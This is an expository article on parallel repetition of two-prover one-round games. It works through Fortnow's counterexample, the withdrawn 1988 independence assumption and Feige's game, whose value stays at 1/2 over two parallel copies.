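# Two-Prover Games Whose Value Parallel Repetition Fails to Reduce as Expected

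## What is a two-prover game, and what does repeating it in parallel mean?

In a two-prover game, a verifier questions two provers who cannot talk to each other while answering. The verifier draws a pair of questions at random, sends one to each prover, and accepts or rejects the two answers by a rule that everyone knows beforehand. Complexity theorists, who study how hard problems are for computers, use these games as a model of proof. The provers try to convince the verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier, who has much less computing power than they do, should rarely accept a false one.

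Parallel repetition means asking several independent sets of questions at once and accepting only if the provers pass on every set. For some games, two provers who can cheat successfully on one set with probability 1/2 can pass ten sets with probability much higher than $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, which is their chance if they treat each set separately.

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced the model in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (1988). Earlier interactive proofs had a single prover, and Ben-Or and colleagues added a second for cryptographic reasons. They wanted zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier of a statement while revealing nothing else. The known constructions for the large class of statements called NP relied on the unproven assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The new model removed the need for this assumption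 by using two provers who cannot communicate with each other. The paper illustrates this with a bank customer who proves her identity by inserting two cards, instead of one, into a machine that keeps the cards from communicating.

Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, illustrate why separating the provers helps with the example of two suspects whom Scotland Yard is questioning about a bank robbery. If the suspects are innocent, separate rooms work in their favour, because matching stories from people who could not confer are more convincing than one story told jointly. Guilty suspects can rehearse an alibi beforehand for as long as they like, but they cannot foresee the questions or find out during the interrogation what the other has been asked.

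### The game, written out

Raz's *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games* gives the standard definition. A game $G$ consists of two finite sets of questions, $X$ for the first prover and $Y$ for the second, two finite sets of answers, $A$ and $B$, a probability distribution $\pi$ on pairs of questions, and a rule $V$ that assigns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject) to every combination $(x, y, a, b)$. The verifier draws $(x,y)$ from $\pi$, sends $x$ to the first prover and $y$ to the second, receives answers $a$ and $b$, and accepts if $V(x,y,a,b)=1$. Both provers know $\pi$ and $V$. Neither sees the other's question, but the questions may be correlated under $\pi$, so a prover's own question can reveal a lot about the other's.

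A strategy is a pair of functions, $f: X \to A$ and $g: Y \to B$, which the provers agree on in advance. The value of the game is the best acceptance probability that any strategy achieves:

$$\mathrm{val}(G) = \max_{f,g} \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\big[V(x,y,f(x),g(y))=1\big].$$

A small example helps. Suppose two provers claim that they can colour the corners of a triangle with two colours so that neighbouring corners always differ. This is false, since two of the three corners must share a colour. The verifier picks a corner at random and sends it to the first prover, then flips a coin and sends the second prover either the same corner or the next one clockwise. Each prover replies with a colour. If the corners were the same, the colours must agree; if they were neighbours, the colours must differ. (This is the smallest case of what Raz's survey calls the odd cycle game.)

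There are six equally likely pairs of questions. To win on all six, the provers would have to agree on every corner and differ across every edge. This would require a proper two-colouring of the triangle, which doesn't exist, so every strategy loses on at least one pair. If both provers answer from the same colouring, in which only one edge has matching ends, they lose on exactly one pair, so the value is 5/6.

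That number is also the highest probability with which provers can fool the verifier about the triangle. A full proof system has a game for each statement that might come up, and its soundness error is the highest probability with which provers can make the verifier accept a false statement, which is the largest value among the games for false statements. Feige and Kilian (1994), in *Two Prover Protocols*, pair this with completeness, which requires the verifier always to accept honest provers when the statement is true, so the game has value 1. If the provers had made their claim about a square, they could have coloured it honestly and won every time.

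### Coins do not help

The definition of a strategy leaves no room for chance, which may look like an unfair restriction. Real provers could toss coins, or carry identical lists of random numbers into their separate rooms. Schmidt, Storgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Guess your neighbor's input*, allow for this from the start and define a classical strategy as one with shared randomness. The value comes out the same, and Holenstein, in *Parallel Repetition*, gives the short argument. Let $r$ be the random string that the provers share, and let $f_r$ and $g_r$ be the functions they use when the string is $r$. Then

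$$\Pr[\text{accept}] = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[V(x,y,f_r(x),g_r(y))=1\big]\Big] \le \max_r \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[V(x,y,f_r(x),g_r(y))=1\big].$$

If the provers share a random string, their winning probability is an average over the possible strings. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so some particular string $r$ does at least as well, and the provers can fix it beforehand and play without randomness. Private coins are a special case of shared randomness, because the provers could read them off disjoint parts of a shared string.

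Shared randomness never raises the provers' chance of cheating successfully. In the triangle game, shared coins would let the provers vary the bad edge unpredictably, but they would still lose one time in six. Honest provers do have a use for randomness in zero-knowledge proofs, where Ben-Or and colleagues give them a shared random tape to keep the verifier from learning too much.

The averaging argument covers only ordinary randomness. Provers who share an entangled quantum state can correlate their answers in ways that no random choice among pairs of functions can reproduce, and Schmidt and colleagues define a separate quantum value for them. Here $\mathrm{val}(G)$ always means the classical value.

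### Three ways to repeat a game

A verifier who accepts a false claim about a triangle five times in six is unreliable. To reduce this error, the verifier can play the game $n$ times with independently drawn questions and accept only if the provers win every time. Each of the $n$ instances is called a copy of the game (many papers say "coordinate" or "round").

Requiring provers to pass every copy makes sense only if honest provers never fail. The original definition by Ben-Or and colleagues only required the verifier to accept true statements with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. If honest provers passed each copy with probability only 2/3, they would pass ten independent copies less than 2% of the time. The same paper shows how to convert any two-prover proof system into one that accepts true statements with certainty. After this conversion, honest provers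 pass however many copies are played, and the only question is how fast repetition reduces dishonest provers' chance of passing.

In sequential repetition, the provers answer each copy before they see the questions for the next, and their highest probability of winning all $n$ copies is exactly $\mathrm{val}(G)^n$. Once the questions from the first $i-1$ copies are fixed, each prover's answer in copy $i$ depends only on that prover's new question, so the two provers are playing a strategy for $G$. The verifier draws the new questions independently of the old ones, so the provers win copy $i$ with probability at most $\mathrm{val}(G)$. This holds for every possible history, so they win all $n$ copies with probability at most $\mathrm{val}(G)^n$. They achieve this bound by playing their best strategy for $G$ in every copy. Sequential repetition takes $n$ rounds of conversation, and the provers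 have to stay apart throughout.

Another way to play $n$ copies is to use a new pair of provers for each copy, keep all $2n$ provers separated, and question them all in one round. Each prover sees only one question, so whether copy $i$ is won depends only on the questions in copy $i$. The copies are therefore independent, and the best probability of winning them all is again $\mathrm{val}(G)^n$.

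Parallel repetition keeps the original two provers and the single round. The verifier draws $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ independently from $\pi$, sends $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to the first prover and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to the second, and collects $n$ answers from each. It accepts if $V(x_i,y_i,a_i,b_i)=1$ for every $i$. The result, $G^n$, is a two-prover game with larger question and answer sets. A strategy for it is a pair of functions $f: X^n \to A^n$ and $g: Y^n \to B^n$. The verifier handles each copy separately, but as Raz notes, a prover's answer to any one question may depend on all the questions that prover received.

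| Way of repeating $n$ times | Rounds | Provers | Best chance of winning every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | $n$ | 2 | $\mathrm{val}(G)^n$ |
| Fresh pair for each copy | 1 | $2n$ | $\mathrm{val}(G)^n$ |
| Parallel | 1 | 2 | between $\mathrm{val}(G)^n$ and $\mathrm{val}(G)$ |

The triangle game illustrates how many strategies parallel repetition adds. In a single copy, each prover chooses among 8 functions, one for each way of assigning two colours to three corners. A prover who treats two copies separately therefore has $8 \times 8 = 64$ options. A prover who looks at both questions before answering either one chooses among $4^9 = 262{,}144$ functions from the 9 pairs of corners to the 4 pairs of colours. Most of these are useless, and whether any of them beats the best of the 64 depends on the game.

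### Two easy bounds

Two inequalities hold for every game and every $n$:

$$\mathrm{val}(G)^n \;\le\; \mathrm{val}(G^n) \;\le\; \mathrm{val}(G).$$

The value of the repeated game is at least $\mathrm{val}(G)^n$, because the provers can use their best single-copy strategy in each copy and ignore the rest. The copies are then independent, so the provers win all $n$ with probability $\mathrm{val}(G)^n$. Hązła, Holenstein and Rao (2016) state this as the easy direction in *Forbidden Subgraph Bounds for Parallel Repetition and the Density Hales-Jewett Theorem*, and add that the true value may be higher because the provers can mix information across copies.

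For the upper bound, winning every copy is no more likely than winning the first copy, so it is enough to show that no strategy for $G^n$ wins the first copy with probability above $\mathrm{val}(G)$. Once the questions in copies 2 to $n$ are fixed, the first prover's answer in copy 1 depends only on $x_1$ and the second prover's only on $y_1$, so they are playing an ordinary strategy for $G$ and win that copy with probability at most $\mathrm{val}(G)$. This holds for every choice of the fixed questions, so it also holds on average over them.

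For two copies of the triangle game, the bounds are $25/36$ and $30/36$. For ten copies, they are about 0.16 and 0.83, so far apart that these bounds alone give the verifier a nearly useless guarantee.

Some games meet the lower bound exactly. In one such game, each prover receives an independent random bit, and the verifier accepts if the second prover names the first prover's bit. The value is 1/2. In $n$ parallel copies, the second prover has to name $n$ bits that are independent of its own questions, so the probability of success is exactly $(1/2)^n$ whatever strategy the provers use. The counterexamples to the expected rate have values strictly above the lower bound, and one of them reaches the upper bound with two copies.

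Provers facing $2k$ copies can group them into $k$ pairs and play their best two-copy strategy on each pair, so $\mathrm{val}(G^{2k}) \ge \mathrm{val}(G^2)^k$. If $\mathrm{val}(G^2)$ exceeds $\mathrm{val}(G)^2$, the expected formula fails for every even number of copies, by a factor that grows exponentially with $k$.

### Why repeat in parallel, and why expect a power?

Suppose the designer of a proof system wants an error below 1% in the triangle game. If the probabilities multiply, 26 copies are enough. Repeating the game sequentially takes 26 rounds, and using a new pair of provers for each copy takes 52 separated provers. Parallel repetition would need only two provers and a single exchange of messages, which is why Feige and Kilian treated its power to reduce error as a major open problem in 1994.

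Keeping to one round is also useful because a one-round game is the same thing as a constraint problem on a graph, as O'Donnell and Chen (2005) point out in *Label Cover and 2-Prover 1-Round Game*. The questions are the vertices, the answers are their labels, and each possible pair of questions is an edge with a constraint. The value of the game is the largest (weighted) fraction of constraints that any labelling satisfies. The triangle game becomes a ring of six constraints, at most five of which can be satisfied together. Lowering the value of games that start below 1, while keeping games of value 1 at 1, therefore produces constraint problems with a large gap in value between solvable and unsolvable instances.

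Many proofs that even approximate solutions are hard to compute start from such problems. Raz describes how parallel repetition helps with projection games, in which every answer by one prover leaves the other exactly one acceptable reply. The PCP theorem, a central result of complexity theory, implies that it is NP-hard to tell projection games of value 1 from those of value at most 0.9, even when the answers have constant length. A constant number of parallel copies is enough to replace 0.9 with any smaller positive constant.

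As for the rate, the obvious guess was $\mathrm{val}(G)^n$, and for a single prover the guess is correct. Oded Goldreich (2023), in *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems*, writes out a full proof that if the best prover passes one copy with probability $p$, the best prover passes $k$ parallel copies with probability exactly $p^k$. The one-round case shows the idea. Write $q(x,a)$ for the probability that the verifier accepts answer $a$ to question $x$. A lone prover sees the whole question and picks the best answer to it, so $p = \mathbb{E}_x[\max_a q(x,a)]$. With $k$ copies,

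$$\mathbb{E}_{x_1,\dots,x_k}\Big[\max_{a_1,\dots,a_k} \prod_{i} q(x_i,a_i)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{x_1,\dots,x_k}\Big[\prod_{i} \max_{a_i} q(x_i,a_i)\Big] = p^k.$$

If non-negative factors each depend on a separate variable, the maximum of their product is the product of their maxima. If the factors are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. For longer conversations, Goldreich applies these two facts repeatedly, working backward from the end of a tree of all possible exchanges.

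With two provers, the maximum is outside the average, because each prover must choose a whole function without seeing the other's question, so the calculation above no longer works. Goldreich warns that even for one prover we can't simply assume that playing the copies independently is best, and that for several provers this assumption is wrong. Fortnow and colleagues had assumed that parallel runs would behave independently, as they do with one prover, so long as the protocol gave the provers no way to communicate.

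## Why was the claim that parallel copies behave independently withdrawn?

In a paper for a June 1988 complexity theory conference at Georgetown University, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser (1988) assumed that parallel copies behave independently. They used this assumption to argue that provers never need many rounds, where a round consists of the verifier's messages to the provers and their replies. By the following spring, Fortnow had a four-line game in which the assumption fails.

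The 1988 paper claimed two results. The first was that two provers can prove in a single round anything that one prover can prove in a long conversation. The second was that three provers can prove in two rounds anything that any number of provers can prove in any number of rounds. In the notation of Fortnow (1989), in *Complexity-Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, the claims are

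$$\mathrm{IP}(1,\mathrm{poly}) \subseteq \mathrm{IP}(2,1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{IP}(\mathrm{poly},\mathrm{poly}) = \mathrm{IP}(3,2).$$

The first number in each bracket is the number of provers, and the second is the number of rounds. "Poly" stands for any number that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the statement.

No result this strong was known for a single prover. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* reports that complexity theorists could compress any fixed number of rounds with one prover into a single exchange. If the number of rounds grew with the length of the statement, they could only cut it by a constant factor.

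### Why fewer rounds called for parallel repetition

Any one-prover proof can be rewritten so that the verifier's messages are just coin tosses, by a theorem of Goldwasser and Sipser that Babai describes. Suppose such a proof has 100 rounds. The prover's reply in each round may depend on the tosses so far but not on later ones. The verifier could save rounds by sending all 100 messages at once, but a dishonest prover would then know the later tosses when choosing the early replies, and might be able to cheat.

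With a second prover, the verifier can check for this. The verifier picks one of the 100 rounds at random, sends the second prover only the tosses up to that round, and asks for the reply that belongs there. The second prover can't look ahead, so its replies to all such questions form a legitimate strategy for the original conversation. If the first prover follows that strategy throughout, the two provers are no more likely to convince the verifier of a false statement than a single prover was in the original proof. If the first prover departs from it anywhere, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of picking a round where the two disagree.

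The conversation now takes one round, but cheating provers may succeed up to about 99% of the time. Bringing that below one in a thousand takes about 690 repetitions. Running them one after another would take far more rounds than the 100 the proof started with. In parallel, 690 are enough if the copies behave independently.

Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, use a similar cross-check and repeat it sequentially. Their verifier puts up to $n^c$ questions to the first prover, where $n$ is the length of the statement and $c$ is a constant, and then puts one of them, chosen at random, to the second. Provers who cheat pass with probability at most $1-n^{-c}$, so after $n^{c+1}$ repetitions they survive with probability at most

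$$(1-n^{-c})^{n^{c+1}} < e^{-n}.$$

This is the usual guarantee of sequential repetition. Babai and colleagues add that it holds even if the provers confer between rounds, so the provers only have to be apart during each round.

In the 1994 journal version of their paper, Fortnow and colleagues explain that their 1988 arguments needed to reduce the error of certain protocols by running them in parallel. They had guarded only against the provers communicating through the protocol itself. Over several rounds, the verifier can pass information between the provers if its question to one depends on the other's earlier answer.

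### Fortnow's game

Fortnow's thesis refutes the assumption of independence with a game that has one round and uses only single bits. The verifier draws two independent, uniformly random bits, sends $x$ to the first prover and $y$ to the second, and receives the bits $a$ and $b$ in reply. (The thesis uses the letters $a$ and $b$ for the questions and $c$ and $d$ for the answers.) The verifier accepts if

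$$(x \vee a) \neq (y \vee b),$$

where $\vee$ means "or": $x \vee a$ is 1 if at least one of the two bits is 1, and 0 if both are 0.

The first prover's final bit is $x \vee a$ and the second's is $y \vee b$, and the provers win if these bits differ. A prover's final bit is 1 if the prover receives a 1, and otherwise equals the prover's answer. Each prover therefore only has to decide how to answer a 0, which leaves four strategies to check.

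| First prover's answer to 0 | Second prover's answer to 0 | Question pairs $(x,y)$ won | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0,1) and (1,0) | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | (0,0) and (0,1) | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | (0,0) and (1,0) | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 0 |

The value of the game is 1/2. *Probabilistic Games*, lecture notes from KTH in Stockholm, gives the same value for a slightly different version, in which a prover who receives a 1 must answer 1 and the two answers must differ.

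The provers always lose on the question pair $(1,1)$, because both final bits are then 1. They can win on any one of the other three pairs, but no single strategy wins on all three. To win on $(0,1)$, the first prover must answer 0 when asked 0. To win on $(1,0)$, the second prover must do the same. If both do, their final bits match on $(0,0)$ and they lose.

The provers can't communicate in this game. It has only one round, so the verifier can't pass one prover's answer to the other. The two questions are also independent, so each prover's question reveals nothing about the other's. If preventing communication were enough to make parallel copies independent, the provers' best chance of winning both of two copies would be $(1/2)^2 = 1/4$.

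### Two copies

When two copies are played in parallel, the first prover receives $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, and the second receives $y_1$ and $y_2$. In Fortnow's strategy, each prover answers 0 in both copies if both of its questions are 0, and otherwise answers 1 in both.

A prover whose questions are both 0 has a final bit of 0 in each copy. A prover with any other pair of questions answers 1 in both copies, so both final bits are 1. Each prover therefore has the same final bit in both copies, and the provers win both copies or lose both. They win if exactly one of them received two 0s. The outcomes for the 16 equally likely combinations of questions are as follows.

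| First prover's questions | Second has 0,0 | Second has 0,1 | Second has 1,0 | Second has 1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | lose | win | win | win |
| 0,1 | win | lose | lose | lose |
| 1,0 | win | lose | lose | lose |
| 1,1 | win | lose | lose | lose |

Six of the 16 combinations win. The same number follows from multiplying probabilities. One given prover receives two 0s with probability 1/4 and the other receives something else with probability 3/4, and this can happen in two ways:

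$$2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac38.$$

Provers who play the copies separately can win both on only 4 of the 16 combinations. For example, if both provers always answer 0, they win both copies only when the second prover's question is the opposite of the first prover's in each copy, which happens for one combination in each row.

No other strategy does better than 3/8. This follows from a variant of the game that Holenstein describes, in which the verifier never asks the hopeless pair $(1,1)$ and draws one of the other three pairs with probability 1/3 each. No strategy wins on all three, so the value of the variant is 2/3, and two copies of it can't be easier to win than one. In Fortnow's game, the provers can win both copies only if neither copy has the questions $(1,1)$, which happens with probability $9/16$. Given that, the remaining questions are distributed exactly as in two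 copies of the variant. The provers therefore win both copies of Fortnow's game with probability at most

$$\tfrac{9}{16} \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac38.$$

Two copies of the variant have 9 equally likely combinations of questions, and Fortnow's strategy wins on 6 of them. The provers therefore win with probability 2/3, the same as the value of a single copy, whereas independence would give 4/9. Removing the one question pair that the provers always lose is enough to stop the second copy from lowering their chance of winning.

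### What happens with more copies

In Fortnow's original game, a second copy does help the verifier, and further copies help more. Fortnow's thesis gives a short argument for this. The verifier rejects if any copy has the questions $(1,1)$, and each copy avoids them with probability 3/4, so

$$\mathrm{val}(G^n) \le \left(\tfrac34\right)^n.$$

If $n$ is even, provers who use Fortnow's strategy on each pair of copies win all $n$ copies with probability $(3/8)^{n/2}$. The true value lies between this lower bound and the upper bound.

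| Copies | If copies were independent | Fortnow's strategy on each pair | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0074 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.000055 | 0.0032 |

The gain over independent play is a factor of 3/2 for each pair of copies, so it reaches about 7.6 with ten copies and about 58 with twenty. If the copies were independent, a verifier could keep the provers' chance of winning them all below 1% with seven copies, since $(1/2)^7$ is about 0.8%. But provers who use Fortnow's strategy on three pairs of copies and an ordinary strategy on the seventh copy win all seven about 2.6% of the time. The bound of $(3/4)^n$ guarantees a chance below 1% with 17 or more copies.

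This bound works because the game has a question pair on which the provers always lose. Fortnow had no argument for games without such a pair. The thesis reports that the error still decayed exponentially in every counterexample found so far, but that there was no proof for games in general. The journal version, published five years later, repeats this and lists as an open question whether running a protocol $m$ times in parallel necessarily makes the error exponentially small in $m$.

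### The correction

The thesis says that the two claims about rounds "remain unproven because of this faulty assumption." It conjectures that both are true but predicts that proving them will take new techniques. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser (1990) published a two-page correction, *Errata for On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, in that year's proceedings of the same conference series. The 1994 version puts "proof" in quotation marks when it refers to the 1988 argument, calls the assumption "fallacious", and includes Fortnow's game to show why.

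Later writers describe the withdrawn claim differently. O'Donnell and Chen write that the 1988 paper claimed $\mathrm{val}(G^k) = \mathrm{val}(G)^k$. Holenstein calls the bound of $\mathrm{val}(G)^n$ a conjecture that Fortnow's example later disproved. The 1988 authors themselves describe it as a step they took for granted in proving something else, not as a theorem or a conjecture. Sources also differ on whom to credit for the counterexample. Hązła and colleagues cite the 1988 paper and its errata for the first game with $\mathrm{val}(G^2) > \mathrm{val}(G)^2$, while the 1994 version traces the example to Fortnow's thesis.

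Fortnow's game disproved the general assumption, but a single counterexample does not show that parallel repetition fails for every game. The claims about rounds could still have been true, and the particular protocols in the 1988 paper could still have worked under parallel repetition.

### How the lost theorems came back

The first claim was re-established sooner than the second. In December 1989, Cai, Lipton and Condon showed in *On Bounded Round Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems* that two provers can prove in a bounded number of rounds anything one prover can prove in an unlimited number, with an error below any chosen positive constant. They proved that for one particular one-round protocol, which simulates a long conversation, running many copies in parallel reduces the error. The 1988 paper had assumed this step without proof.

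A constant error still did not meet the definition in the 1994 paper, which requires the error to shrink exponentially with the length of the statement. *PSPACE is provable by two provers in one round* (Cai, Condon and Lipton, 1991) proved that every problem in PSPACE has a proof with two provers, one round and exponentially small error. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of the input length. Adi Shamir had already proved that these are exactly the problems with one-prover interactive proofs, so the 1991 theorem restores the first claim in full.

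The second claim was re-established less directly, using a part of the 1988 project unrelated to repetition. Fortnow and colleagues had shown that every problem with a multi-prover proof belongs to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can guess a solution and check it in exponential time. Here, the guess is a table of the provers' answers to every possible question. The computer then goes through every possible sequence of the verifier's coin tosses and counts how often the verifier would accept those answers.

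In January 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved the converse by constructing a two-prover protocol for every problem in NEXP. Their protocol takes many rounds, and Babai wrote soon afterwards that the power of multi-prover proofs with a bounded number of rounds was still an open question. Any problem that has a multi-prover proof, however many provers and rounds it uses, lies in NEXP, so it also has a protocol of the kind they constructed. Researchers therefore needed only to reduce this kind of protocol to a single round, not to find a general method for compressing multi-prover proofs.

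A series of papers by Cai, Condon, Lipton, Lapidot, Shamir, Feige and Lovász showed that every problem in NEXP has a proof with two provers, one round and exponentially small error. This is stronger than the 1988 claim, which allowed three provers and two rounds. Fortnow and colleagues noted in 1994 that these proofs rely on special properties of the Babai–Fortnow–Lund protocol and give no way to run an arbitrary multi-prover protocol in parallel.

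The theorems about rounds were thus established well before anyone understood parallel repetition in general. In the abstract of *Two-Prover One-Round Proof Systems* (1992), Feige and Lovász announce that two provers and one round are enough for all of NEXP, but say it is still an open question whether parallel repetition reduces the error of such proofs.

### Independence and exponential decay

Feige and Lovász made a conjecture weaker than the 1988 assumption of independence. As stated in *The Parallel Repetition Conjecture for Trees is True* (Verbitsky, 1995), it says that the provers' chance of winning $n$ parallel copies is exponentially small in $n$. For a game of value 1/2, independence would make this chance exactly $(1/2)^n$. The conjecture requires only that it be at most $c^n$ for some constant $c$ below 1, which may be much closer to 1 than to 1/2.

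Fortnow's game violates independence but still satisfies the conjecture, because its value falls exponentially. In the long run, each added copy multiplies the value, on average, by a factor between $\sqrt{3/8}$ (about 0.61) and 0.75. Raz later proved the conjecture for every two-prover game with value below 1, with a rate of decay that can be much slower than independence would give.

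## How can two copies of a game be as easy to win as one?

A second copy of Fortnow's game lowers the provers' best chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/8, a smaller drop than independence would give. In *On the Success Probability of the Two Provers in One-Round Proof Systems* (1991), Uriel Feige described a game in which the provers' best chance is 1/2 with either one copy or two.

### The rules of Feige's game

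The verifier sends independent, uniformly random bits $x$ to the first prover, Alice, and $y$ to the second, Bob. Each replies with 0, 1 or "pass". As Schmidt and colleagues state the rule, the provers win if exactly one of them passes and the other names the bit that the passer received.

Suppose Alice receives 1 and Bob receives 0. They win if Alice passes and Bob answers 1, or if Bob passes and Alice answers 0. The other seven combinations of answers lose.

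If Bob always had to guess Alice's bit, the provers' best chance of winning $n$ copies would be $(1/2)^n$. Feige's game instead lets the provers choose who guesses. Schmidt and colleagues describe it as the "or" of two games, one in which Alice always guesses and one in which Bob does.

### One copy

In a single copy, the provers gain nothing from being able to choose who guesses. Each prover needs a reply to 0 and a reply to 1, which gives them 9 possible plans each and 81 strategies in all. Schmidt and colleagues avoid checking all 81 by counting how many of the four question pairs lead to exactly one pass. This count is always zero, two or four.

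Suppose first that Alice passes on one of her questions and names a bit on the other. When Bob's question is one on which he passes, the provers can win only if Alice gets the question on which she names a bit. When it is one on which he names a bit, they can win only if she gets the question on which she passes. So for each of Bob's two questions, the provers can win on at most one of Alice's, which gives at most two of the four pairs. The same argument applies if Bob passes on only one of his questions.

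In the remaining strategies, each prover either always passes or never does. If both always pass, or neither ever does, they lose every time. If one always passes and the other always names a bit, exactly one prover passes on all four pairs. But the prover who names a bit sees only their own question, and for each question, the bit they name matches the other prover's bit half the time. The provers again win on exactly two pairs.

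So no strategy wins on more than two of the four equally likely pairs. If Alice always passes and Bob always answers 0, they win on the two pairs in which Alice receives 0. The value of the game is therefore 1/2.

O'Donnell and Chen sketch this result in one line, saying that one prover always has to guess a coin flip it knows nothing about. The sketch is incomplete because which prover guesses can depend on the questions. Provers who share an entangled quantum state know no more about each other's bits than ordinary provers do, yet Schmidt and colleagues found a strategy for them that wins 9/16 of the time. The case analysis completes the argument for ordinary provers.

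### Two copies

With two copies in parallel, Alice receives $x_1$ and $x_2$, and Bob receives $y_1$ and $y_2$. Each of them now has $9^4 = 6{,}561$ possible plans. Feige's strategy uses two very simple ones:

| | Alice answers | Bob answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | pass | $y_2$ |
| Copy 2 | $x_1$ | pass |

Exactly one prover passes in each copy, so the provers only need the guesses to be right. In copy 1, Bob has to name Alice's question $x_1$, and he answers $y_2$. In copy 2, Alice has to name Bob's question $y_2$, and she answers $x_1$. Each guess is right exactly when

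$$x_1 = y_2.$$

The questions $x_1$ and $y_2$ are independent fair bits, so they are equal with probability 1/2. The provers win both copies when these bits are equal and lose both otherwise. The other two questions, $x_2$ and $y_1$, do not affect the outcome.

No strategy can do better than Feige's, because winning two copies is never easier than winning one. So $\mathrm{val}(G^2) = \mathrm{val}(G) = 1/2$. Feige's strategy wins on 8 of the 16 equally likely combinations of questions, whereas provers who play their best one-copy strategy separately in each copy win on only 4, a probability of 1/4.

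Two sets of questions show the strategy at work.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's questions $(x_1, x_2)$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Bob's questions $(y_1, y_2)$ | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Alice's answers | (pass, 1) | (pass, 1) |
| Bob's answers | (1, pass) | (0, pass) |
| Copy 1 | Bob names 1, and Alice had 1: win | Bob names 0, but Alice had 1: lose |
| Copy 2 | Alice names 1, and Bob had 1: win | Alice names 1, but Bob had 0: lose |

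The two provers win in set A, where they receive opposite bits in each copy, and lose in set B, where they receive identical bits in each copy. Alice sees the same questions in both sets and gives the same answers, so she can't tell whether they are winning. The result depends only on how Alice's question in the first copy compares with Bob's in the second.

The provers also have to take turns guessing. If Bob guessed in both copies, he would succeed only 1/4 of the time.

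A course handout from the University of Washington presents the same game as "Noninteractive Agreement", with players called Anna and Venkat. The verifier flips a coin for each player, and each makes a claim such as "Anna got sent the coin 0". They win if they make the same claim and it is true. A claim about one's own coin corresponds to passing, since a player can always get that coin right.

In the two-copy strategy for this version, both players always make their first claim about Anna's first coin and their second about Venkat's second coin, and they act as if these two coins had landed the same way. Anna knows one of the coins and Venkat knows the other, so each can complete both claims. If the coins did land the same way, the players agree and are right in both copies. Otherwise, their claims differ in both copies.

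Feige's idea also works with more players. *Parallel repetition for entangled k-player games via fast quantum search* (2015) gives a game in which each of $k$ players receives an independent random bit. The players can win all $k$ parallel copies with probability 1/2, the same as for one copy.

### No fixed discount for each copy

Feige's game also rules out a natural way of proving that parallel repetition works. One might hope to calculate a factor $r(G)$ for each game $G$, below 1 whenever the value of $G$ is below 1, such that playing $G$ alongside any other game $H$ lowers the provers' chance by at least that factor:

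$$\mathrm{val}(G \text{ and } H \text{ in parallel}) \le r(G)\cdot \mathrm{val}(H).$$

Adding one copy of $G$ at a time would then give a bound of $r(G)^n$ for $n$ copies. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, point out that Feige's game makes this impossible. If $G$ and $H$ are both Feige's game, the inequality becomes $1/2 \le r(G) \cdot 1/2$, so $r(G)$ is at least 1 and the bound is useless. Three or more copies of Feige's game do lower the value, but a proof can't rely on every added copy lowering it.

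Dinur and Steurer avoid the obstacle by measuring something other than the value. In their test, the verifier draws one set of questions for Alice and two independent sets for Bob, then checks whether Bob's two sets of answers require the same winning reply from Alice. The best score for one copy of Feige's game is 1/2, which Bob can achieve by always answering 0. That answer requires Alice to pass whenever her bit is 0.

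With two copies, Feige's strategy passes this test only if $y_2$ matches $x_1$ in both of Bob's draws, which happens with probability 1/4. So under this strategy the new measure drops, even though the value doesn't. Dinur and Steurer guess that no strategy can score higher than 1/4 with two copies, but they did not work it out. Their general theorem does imply that the best score is lower with two copies than with one.

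### Fortnow's rule with three question pairs

Fortnow's game has the same property once the verifier stops asking the pair $(1,1)$, which the provers cannot win, and draws $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$ with probability 1/3 each. The value is then 2/3 for both one copy and two. As Holenstein describes the rule, if both provers receive 0, exactly one of them must answer 1, and if one of them receives 1, the other must answer 0.

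Holenstein also shows that the one-copy limit of 2/3 holds for a much wider class of provers. Let $p$ be the probability that Alice answers 0 to a 0, and let $q$ be the same probability for Bob. The provers win on $(0,1)$ with probability $p$ and on $(1,0)$ with probability $q$. To win on $(0,0)$, at least one of them must answer 1, which happens with probability at most $(1-p)+(1-q)$. Averaging over the three pairs gives

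$$\tfrac13\big(p + q + (1-p) + (1-q)\big) = \tfrac23.$$

This assumes only that neither prover's answer reveals the other's question, so the non-signalling value is also 2/3. Entanglement doesn't help the provers here, although it does in Feige's game.

For two copies, Holenstein has each prover swap its two questions and send them back as answers. Alice answers $x_2$ in copy 1 and $x_1$ in copy 2, and Bob does the same with $y_2$ and $y_1$. Alice's final bit, $x \vee a$, is then $x_1 \vee x_2$ in both copies, and Bob's is $y_1 \vee y_2$ in both. Fortnow's own two-copy strategy produces the same final bits from different answers. The nine equally likely combinations turn out as follows.

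| Copy 1 questions $(x_1,y_1)$ | Copy 2 has (0,0) | Copy 2 has (0,1) | Copy 2 has (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | lose | win | win |
| (0,1) | win | win | lose |
| (1,0) | win | lose | win |

The provers win both copies on six of the nine combinations and lose both on the other three. Each row of the table contains two wins, so for any questions in copy 1, the questions from copy 2 are winning answers two times in three. No strategy can win a single copy more often than this.

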